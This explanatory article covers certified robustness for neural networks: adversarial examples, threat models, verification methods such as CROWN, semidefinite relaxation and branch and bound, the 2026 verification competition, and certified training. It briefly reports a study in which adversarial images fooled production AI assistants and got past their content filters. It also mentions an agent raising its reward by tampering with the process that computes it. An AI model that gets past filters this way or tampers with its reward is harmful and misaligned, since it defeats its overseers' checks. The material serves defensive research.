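# Certified robustness for neural networks, and designs that remove the threat instead

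## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input, within a stated set of changes, can alter a neural network's output. Research on such proofs, known as certified robustness, grew out of work on image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers had found that alterations too small for a person to notice could make accurate networks give wrong answers, and many of the practical remedies had failed. Some engineers instead remove the opportunity for an attack, for example by never feeding the network data that an attacker controls.

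### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label, or class, from a fixed list. A neural network receives the photograph as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class ("panda", "gibbon" and so on) and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step called softmax often converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and an attack succeeds when it reduces the margin to zero.

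An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) produced such images for deep networks by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The change was hardly perceptible and could also fool a second network trained on different data. Commercial systems are still vulnerable. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) altered images using only publicly available vision models and tested them on production assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks used techniques about a decade old. In tests on misidentifying people and getting past content filters, they worked between 22% and 100% of the time across six models.

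### What the attacker may change

Any claim about robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Work on certification mostly assumes a "white-box" attacker, who has the network's architecture and all its weights. The perturbation set is the set of all altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. For images, this is usually every point within some distance ε of the original, and three ways of measuring that distance are common.

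The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the list. An attacker may change every pixel at once, as long as each change stays within the same small limit. The best-known example in the field is a picture of a panda that the network GoogLeNet labels a gibbon after such a change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

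The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used it to look for the smallest change that flips an image's label, and in one example changed the label from whale to turtle. For GoogLeNet, the length of the changes it found averaged about 0.2% of the length of the image, treating both as vectors.

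The ℓ0 distance counts how many pixels differ but does not limit how much each one differs. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that changing a single pixel was enough to change the prediction for 68.36% of test images from CIFAR-10 and 16.04% of those from ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a collection of ordinary photographs in a thousand classes.

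The usual test budgets for CIFAR-10, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes from a public leaderboard, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who changes each of them by 8/255 covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change one number by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a certificate for one budget does not by itself give a certificate for the other. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three distances matches human perception exactly.

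### Robustness at a point

With a distance d fixed, the formal definition is short. A classifier f is robust at an input x with radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A certificate must cover every image within the budget, and there are too many to check one at a time. An 8-bit CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each, which gives up to about 10^3,780 possible images.

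*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that follow from this definition. Verification checks whether a classifier f is robust at an input x for a given radius ε. Certification takes only f and x, and finds a radius greater than zero at which f is robust at x. This certified radius need not be the largest one possible. A program that can always determine whether f is robust at a given radius can also find a certified radius by binary search.

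A method is sound if it never certifies an input that can be attacked. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Soundness makes a certificate trustworthy, but when an incomplete method fails to find a proof, the input may be vulnerable or the method may be too crude. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) frames the task as finding the smallest value, over all points in the perturbation set, of the correct class's score minus a rival's score. If that minimum is above zero for every rival, no attack within the set can succeed. Solving the problem exactly gives a complete method. Computing a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum gives a sound but usually incomplete method that needs far less computation. Exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the common component that replaces negative values with zero, and the running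 time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The main families of methods bound the outputs of a trained network, limit the network's sensitivity in advance, or take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

To compare whole models, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the method certifies at a stated radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack may cause errors that this one missed.

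### A linear classifier worked by hand

For one kind of model the floor and the ceiling meet. A linear classifier with two classes computes the score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and picks the class by the sign of s. Suppose the attacker adds a change δ. The score moves by w·δ, which can never exceed ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖ in size (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So the sign cannot flip as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

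|s(x)| / ‖w‖.

For a linear classifier, the attack given by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changes the input by δ = −s(x)·w / ‖w‖², which moves it straight to the decision boundary. The length of this change, |s(x)| / ‖w‖, equals the certified radius, so the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

With weights w = (3, 4), bias b = −5 and input (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The norm of the weights is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 0. If the designer multiplies w and b by ten, the score rises to 200 but the distance is still 4, so a high score alone is no evidence of robustness. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7, and the distance falls to 20/7, or about 2.86. With more than two classes, one divides the predicted class's margin over each rival by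 the norm of the difference between their weight vectors, and the smallest result is the distance.

A model can be easy to certify and still easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of the images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, a change that leaves such digits readable to people, the error rate rose to 99%. No attack of this size on a linear model can do more damage, so the remaining 1% is also the model's exact certified accuracy at radius 0.25. The attack works because changing each pixel shifts the model's score by only 0.25 times the size of that pixel's weight, but the shifts from all 784 pixels add up in the same direction.

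A classifier can also be robust without a certificate. Suppose the owner of a linear classifier with wide margins hides it behind an interface that returns only labels. The classifier is as robust as before, but an outsider who does not know that it is linear cannot prove this by testing. Even if a million altered images all get the same label, the next one might not. When a network is large, even its owner may be unable to prove that it is robust. According to Li and colleagues, most incomplete methods cannot certify high robustness for networks that resist attacks well in practice, although complete verification sometimes can when the network is small.

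### Why tests against known attacks fell short

The most durable practical defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is on input x with true label y. In practice the trainer first attacks each training image, taking repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. Then the trainer updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly.

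This partly works. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison reaches 75.28% under the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Further gains seem to require much more computation. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law under which accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, after about 10^30 arithmetic operations of training.

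All of these attack figures measure empirical robustness, which is accuracy under the attacks that somebody tried. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so the attacks used in training and in the final test may both miss the worst change. Another defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on every image.

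In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, the signal an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel. Some passed the image through a processing step with no usable gradient, and others added randomness. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. To attack the first kind, the researchers ran the processing step as normal when computing the output, but treated it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. With this and similar methods they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which did not rely on spoiling the gradient, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

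Defences kept failing even as testing improved. By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested against "adaptive" attacks, which are designed with the particular defence in mind. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences it examined, mostly with simpler attacks than the original evaluations had used. Athalye and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker needs only one way through, while "a defender must show no attack can succeed". The case for certificates is that a proof can show this, within its threat model, while no finite series of failed attacks can.

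### Stable is not the same as correct

The definition of robustness compares f(x′) with f(x), not with the true label. If a network classifies a panda as a gibbon, a valid certificate guarantees that it will also classify every nearby image as a gibbon. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that on ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, a standard method based on noisy copies certified 70.06% of the images, but its certified accuracy was 56.08%. About 14% of the images therefore received a certificate for a wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes these cases by using the test set's true labels, which a deployed system does not have.

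A deployed system receives an input x̃ that an attacker may already have altered, so it has to certify x̃ without knowing the clean input. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most r and the system certifies its prediction at x̃ with radius r. Distance is the same in both directions, so the clean input lies within the certified region and the model gives it the same label. The system can then use the prediction. If certification fails, it abstains, perhaps handing the case to a person. Some threat models are not symmetric, and for these the certificate must cover the reverse of the attacker's changes. For example, if the attacker can insert words into a text, the certificate has to cover deletions from the text received.

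Abstaining has drawbacks. At the rate just given, the system would abstain on almost a third of ordinary photographs, and the method runs the network 2,000 times per image. An attacker may also only want to make the system abstain. To prevent this, the classifier must be robust within 2r of the clean input, because only then is every altered version within r of that input also robust at radius r.

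A robustness certificate covers changes to any part of the input, but only up to the certified radius. A structural guarantee instead depends on what the system can read, compute or influence, and it holds whatever the trained weights are. If a network never receives a piece of data, no change to that data, however large, can affect its output. Similarly, an agent that cannot influence the process that computes its reward cannot raise its score by tampering with that process. The network remains just as vulnerable to changes in the inputs it does read.

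## Proving a bound on a trained network's output

Finding a linear classifier's certified radius takes one division. A neural network alternates linear steps with ReLUs, which rule out this shortcut because a unit may pass on a change at one input and block the same change at another. Verification tools therefore use other methods to bound how far a rival class's score can rise relative to the correct class's.

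A very small network is enough to compare the methods. It has one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

When x is negative, both terms are 0. The output rises with x between 0 and 0.5, and then the second term cancels any further rise, so y never exceeds 0.5. Suppose y is the score of a rival class and the correct class always scores 0.7. The margin is then at least 0.2 everywhere, so the network is robust over the whole range. A verifier has to prove that y stays below 0.7 using a method that would also work for a network with thousands of inputs, whose output can't be graphed.

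### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. For a linear layer z = Wx + b, let c list the midpoints between the inputs' limits, and let r list the distances from those midpoints to the limits. The layer's outputs then lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on its output. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

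In the example, the first ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1 and returns one between 0 and 1. The second receives a number between −1.5 and 0.5 and returns one between 0 and 0.5. The difference is largest when the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the upper bound on y is 1. This is above 0.7, so the attempt at a certificate fails.

No real input produces that combination. The first term is 1 only when x = 1, and then the second term is 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, without accounting for their shared input. The same rules would give x − x limits of −2 and 2. The error compounds in a deep network, since each layer starts from limits that are already too wide. Interval bounds are still useful, mainly because a network can be trained to make them tight.

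### Straight lines in place of the ReLU

A better method records how each quantity depends on the input. Suppose that the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. Such units are called stable, and they need no approximation. The difficulty lies in the unstable units, where l is negative and u is positive, so that the graph of the ReLU has a bend within the range. The smallest convex region that contains this bent graph is a triangle with the sides

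ReLU(z) ≥ 0,  ReLU(z) ≥ z,  ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph, so it can serve as a lower bound.

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps an upper line and a lower line for each unit. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its modern form, α-CROWN, as three steps for each layer. First, the verifier computes l and u for every unit from the bounds on earlier layers. Second, it replaces each ReLU with a line. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the unit adds to the output and the lower line where the unit subtracts from it. Third, it substitutes z = Wx + b, which turns a bound in terms of this layer into one in terms of the layer before.

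Repeating the last two steps back to the input leaves a single linear function, g·x + h, that the network's output never exceeds. The largest value of this function within a distance ε of the input x₀ is

g·x₀ + h + ε‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an ℓ∞ attacker and their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 attacker. This is the same calculation as for a linear classifier.

In the example, the first ReLU adds to y and has limits −1 and 1, so its upper line is (x + 1)/2. The second subtracts from y, so it needs a lower line, a(x − 0.5), with the slope a still to choose. Together they give

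y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5a + (0.5 − a)x.

With a = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With a = 1, it reaches 1.5, which is worse. With a = 0.5, the two terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every x. This is the best slope, because the bound is 1 − 0.5a when a is smaller than 0.5 and 1.5a when a is larger.

The original CROWN set each slope by a rule of thumb, using 1 if u was larger than the absolute value of l and 0 otherwise. For the second ReLU, whose limits are −1.5 and 0.5, the rule gives 0, which does not improve the bound. α-CROWN instead tunes the slopes, called α, by gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

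### The limit of treating units one at a time

The tuned bound of 0.75 is still above 0.7, and no other choice of lines will lower it. Even if the verifier uses every side of both triangles, the largest y they allow is at x = 0.5, with 0.75 as the output of the first ReLU and 0 as the output of the second. The first ReLU actually returns 0.5 there, but the point (0.5, 0.75) lies on the edge of its triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the unit's graph. No constraint on the first unit alone can remove this false point without also removing real ones or giving up the convexity that makes the maximum easy to find.

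A constraint on both units can remove the false point. Lowering the input of a ReLU by 0.5 lowers its output by at most 0.5, so ReLU(x) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5 for every x, and the false point violates this inequality. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining gap as an inherent barrier for linear relaxations that can leave a query undecided even when the network has the desired property. The gap also tends to widen as the perturbation grows. Chiu and colleagues point out that a larger radius makes more units unstable, and a triangle replaces the exact line for each of them.

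### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxations link the units through their products. They start from an exact description of the ReLU, in which v = ReLU(z) if and only if

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z  and  v(v − z) = 0.

The last condition requires v to equal either 0 or z, and it contains products of unknowns, which makes the problem hard. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) describe the standard relaxation. The verifier lists all the unknowns in the network, with a 1 at the front, and sets up a matrix P with one entry for each product of two items on the list. Every condition is then linear in the entries of P, except the requirement that those entries be the products of one list of numbers, which is still hard. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that P be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted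 sum of the listed quantities, when computed from the entries of P, is never negative. Solvers can optimise over such matrices in polynomial time.

For the two-ReLU example, the standard version gives 0.75 again. The relaxation allows an input of x = 0.5 with ReLU outputs v₁ = 0.75 and v₂ = 0, provided that the matrix entry for x² is 1 and the entries for x·v₁ and v₁² are both 0.75. For a real input of 0.5, x² would be 0.25.

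A further condition removes the false solution. Let n₁ = v₁ − x and n₂ = v₂ − (x − 0.5), the amounts by which the two ReLUs raise their inputs. None of v₁, v₂, n₁ and n₂ can be negative, so no product of two of them can be negative either. In the false solution, the entries of P give −0.375 for v₁·n₂. The relaxation that Zhang and colleagues study, which they call doubly non-negative, requires all such products to be at least 0. For this example it is exact, and the proof is short. Let t = y − 0.5. Then t equals both n₁ − n₂ and v₁ − v₂ − 0.5. Multiplying these two expressions, and using v₁n₁ = 0 and v₂n₂ = 0, gives

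t² = −n₁v₂ − n₂v₁ − t/2,

so t = −2(t² + n₁v₂ + n₂v₁). Nothing inside the brackets can be negative, so t is at most 0 and y is at most 0.5.

In tests on 100 ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues matched the exact optimum in 95% of instances. But the number of entries in P grows with the square of the number of units, and each step of a standard solver takes time proportional to the cube of P's width. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace P with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. This smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a solution that is only locally best, and its value would not be a valid bound. To address this, they add a procedure that searches for a proof that the solution is the best one overall.

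Pure semidefinite methods are still practical only for small networks. Boyer and colleagues reduced the computation by removing stable units from P and by handling all rival classes in one optimisation, where earlier methods solved a separate problem for each. They tested fully connected networks, including two nine-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. On the wider one, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.015, their method certified 71 of 100 correctly classified images and took an average of about 84 minutes per image, while an earlier semidefinite method certified 56 and took about 203 minutes. But on the narrower one, their method certified only 25 of 96 images, and the earlier method certified 41. Boyer and colleagues also certified 121 of 139 images on a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, in about 35 minutes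 each, though at a radius of only 0.001. According to Chiu and colleagues, semidefinite relaxations take too much computation to be practical above about 10,000 units, while bound propagation in the style of CROWN scales to millions.

Hybrid methods are meant to keep the speed of CROWN and some of the tightness of semidefinite relaxation. They matter most for ℓ2 attackers, because CROWN's separate limits for each unit describe a box, and the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, that factor is about 55. SDP-CROWN, from 2025, uses semidefinite reasoning to derive a tighter linear bound for each layer, then passes that bound backwards through the network as CROWN does. It encloses the possible values in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the units. This works well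 for networks trained to have low sensitivity, but in other networks a weight matrix may tilt and flatten the true region, so that the ellipsoid fits it badly.

The November 2026 version by Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted shape. To avoid solving a large semidefinite problem at every step, it replaces a matrix condition that is slow to check with a simpler one that implies it and that a graphics processor can check quickly. The methods were compared on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255 (about 0.125, a quarter of the usual radius). α-CROWN verified 0.5% of the images, the original SDP-CROWN 9%, and the new version 39.5%, in about 25 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no sound method could verify more than 63.5%.

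### Splitting into cases

To close the gap, branch and bound picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The unit is stable in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

In the example, the first ReLU's input is x itself, so the verifier splits on the sign of x. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU returns 0. The second receives a number between −1.5 and −0.5 and also returns 0, so y = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU returns exactly x. The second is still unstable, with limits −0.5 and 0.5, and its lower line gives

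y ≤ x − a(x − 0.5).

With a = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x. The larger of the two bounds, 0.5, is the exact maximum, so the network is certified with a margin of 0.2. Verifiers tune the slopes again in each case because the best slope can change after a split, as it did here from 0.5 to 1. The split also needs a good bounding method, since interval arithmetic would still give a bound of 1 for positive x.

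For a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of open cases. It bounds the output in each case, discards the cases where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds a real counterexample. The method is complete because once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can settle the case exactly. But each split can double the number of cases, and 20 unstable units allow more than a million combinations.

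Another route gives the same problem to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each unstable unit gets a switch s that is either 0 or 1, and the solver receives the constraints

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u·s,  v ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1, these constraints force v = z, and with s = 0, they force v = 0. If the solver temporarily lets s take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle from before. Such solvers also use branch and bound, splitting on the switches.

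### Why exact verification is hard

The exponential growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A fast method for this problem would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one.

The link is 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A network can represent the formula by using 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, which is the only case where the clause above fails, and it outputs 0 otherwise. If the network has one such unit for each clause and adds up their outputs, the total is 0 exactly when the whole formula holds.

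The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the translation needs a second total, which adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for every variable a. Each term is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can always determine whether both totals can be 0 at the same time can therefore solve any 3-SAT problem. If a counterexample exists, however, linear programming can confirm it in polynomial time, given a list of which units are active.

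Some cases are easy to solve even though the worst case is hard. The annual competition for verification tools includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, which the organisers use to test tools against known answers. Four of the tools solved all 100, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). But the networks that people want to verify have many more units, and the outcome for these usually depends on whether the tool finishes within the time limit.

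### How alpha-beta-CROWN combines the parts

The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, runs branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds on a graphics processor. Computing these bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, so the processor can handle many cases at once. The tool usually attacks the network first to look for a counterexample, since finding one disproves the bound and makes a proof attempt unnecessary.

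The β in the name refers to how the method handles splits. A split adds a condition such as z ≥ 0 on a unit that may be deep inside the network, and this condition does not translate into a simple range for each pixel. β-CROWN adds βz to the upper bound, where β ≥ 0. Within this case z is never negative, so the added term cannot push the bound below the true value. The term lowers the bound only at points where z is negative, which are outside the case and could otherwise inflate the maximum. The tool tunes the slopes α and the multipliers β together by gradient steps. For smaller networks, it can instead compute tight limits for each unit with α-CROWN and pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

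Cutting planes address the limit of treating units one at a time. A cut is a linear inequality that every real input satisfies but some false points violate, such as ReLU(x) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5 in the example. This cut is enough to solve the small example, but in a large network each cut removes only some of the false points. The tool's first method of this kind, GCP-CROWN, added general cuts to bound propagation. A later one, BICCOS, derives cuts from the search. For example, if the verifier has proved that no counterexample has unit 1 active and unit 2 inactive, the inequality s₁ ≤ s₂ on their switches excludes that combination, and the verifier can then apply it in all the other cases.

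*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the linear bounds to shrink the region left to search. In the example, a counterexample would need y to be at least 0.7. The linear bound with a = 0 was y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which reaches 0.7 only when x is at least 0.4, so the verifier can discard every x below 0.4. Because x is always positive in the remaining region, the first ReLU is stable and the bound falls to 0.5 without any split. In larger problems, the smaller region tightens the limits on units throughout the network and leaves fewer cases to split. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool's developers report that clipping cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when they verified stability proofs for neural network controllers.

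### What the tools could prove in 2026

The 2026 competition compared 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each test case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it fails to decide, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across benchmarks. The rules for valid counterexamples had to allow for rounding errors in the networks' arithmetic.

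On the 24 benchmarks of the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN came first with 2,344 points out of 2,400. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,813.6. NeuralSAT came fourth. It solved 89.2% of the cases on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but the organisers counted 86 of its answers as wrong, and the penalties reduced its score for that benchmark to zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

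Four of the benchmarks show roughly what the three best tools can do with image classifiers. The percentages are the share of cases solved, by proof or counterexample.

| Benchmark | Networks | Cases | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet | One residual network, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
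| VGG-16 | One convolutional network, 138 million parameters | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Vision transformer | Two transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |

These shares are not certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, for example, alpha-beta-CROWN found 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples and left 40 cases open. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the rest are harder than average. The most impressive-looking entry, for VGG-16, a well-known network for ordinary photographs, rests on 18 cases. Some allow changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image and others to a single pixel. A change to one pixel can leave most units stable, in which case the network's size is a poor guide to how hard the proof is.

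The transformers are tiny by current standards. One has two layers and the other three, and each has three attention heads, the components that let a transformer relate one part of its input to another. They classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy, and the ℓ∞ perturbation limit is 1/255, an eighth of the usual value. Attention multiplies computed quantities by one another and passes them through a softmax, so a verifier must bound these operations as well as ReLUs. The designers deliberately kept the models small and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify, but the winning tool still left 77 of the 200 cases undecided within the 100-second limit.

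ACT, a tool that ranked tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but there is some reason to doubt this result. The organisers do not know the true answer to most cases, so they can usually penalise a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of this benchmark removed nearly all the images they could attack, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

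Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using mostly the model Opus 4.8. They describe the tool as "vibe-coded", a term for software that a language model writes from instructions in ordinary language. It combines known methods, including α-CROWN's tuned slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they think may be new. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, against 3,164 for alpha-beta-CROWN, which has years of published research behind it. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. These test results are good evidence that Vibecheck's code is sound, but they don't prove it. A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, whoever wrote it, and the organisers hope eventually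 to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

The competition also shows how much the search contributes. One deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, attacks the network, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither gives a proof. It solved 1,551 cases, or 46%. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it found counterexamples but no proofs, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127 and 139 cases.

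More time does not always help, even with networks trained to be easy to verify. In another benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN ran on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. For one CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 2/255, the tool left more than one image in seven undecided.

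## Training networks so that the proof succeeds

Whether a verifier can prove a bound depends on a network's weights as well as on the function they compute. Another network computes exactly the same function as the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5):

y = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x)).

For x between −1 and 1, the inner ReLU receives a number between −0.5 and 1.5 and returns one between 0 and 1.5. The outer ReLU receives a number between −1 and 0.5, so interval bounds prove that y never exceeds 0.5, which is the exact maximum. For the original network, interval bounds gave an upper bound of only 1, and the proof failed. The two networks are equally robust because they give the same output for every input. Certified training searches for weights that make the proof easy, like those of the rewritten network.

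Ordinary training does not favour such weights. In a large network, many positive and negative contributions cancel, but interval arithmetic adds up their sizes. For a network with only linear layers, the tightness of the interval bounds is the ratio of the true output range to the range the intervals give. Research summarised in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) found that this ratio falls with depth and width in an untrained network, and that training on interval bounds raises it if the network is wide enough.

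Adversarial training is not enough to make the proof succeed either. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a branch-and-bound verifier on adversarially trained networks for up to ten minutes per image. One CIFAR-10 network had 73.26% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, another network had 41.62% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified none of the images.

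### An upper bound in place of an attack

For each wrong class i, let mᵢ(x′) be the correct class's score minus the score of class i at the altered input x′. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

L(x′) = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ(x′))),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss falls as any of these differences grows. Adversarial training evaluates it at the worst point x_adv that an attack has found. Certified training instead computes a number bᵢ for each wrong class that mᵢ cannot fall below anywhere in the perturbation set, and puts these numbers into the same formula. The two objectives are

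adversarial: minimise the average of log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ(x_adv))),

certified: minimise the average of log(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ)).

The true worst-case loss lies between the attack's loss and the upper bound. In the original example network, where the correct class always scores 0.7, the smallest margin is 0.2 and the worst-case loss is 0.60. A weak attack that reached only x = 0.25 would find a margin of 0.45 and a loss of 0.49. Interval bounds give b = −0.3 and a loss of 0.85. Reducing the attack's loss may leave the true worst-case loss unchanged, but reducing the upper bound lowers the maximum the true loss can reach. Once the upper bound is below log 2, or about 0.69, every bᵢ must be positive, so the training image has a certificate.

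### Raising the radius gradually

Interval bounds are the usual choice for this objective because they take little computation and have usable gradients. If training starts at the full radius, however, the intervals widen so much from layer to layer that the loss is a poor guide. The original method, from 2018, therefore starts at a radius of zero and raises it to the target over hundreds of passes through the training data. It also moves gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified one by minimising

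κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (upper bound on the worst-case loss),

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Later researchers shortened the schedule by scaling the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate through the layers. De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks for radius 2/255 trained for 160 passes, with the radius rising during 80 of them.

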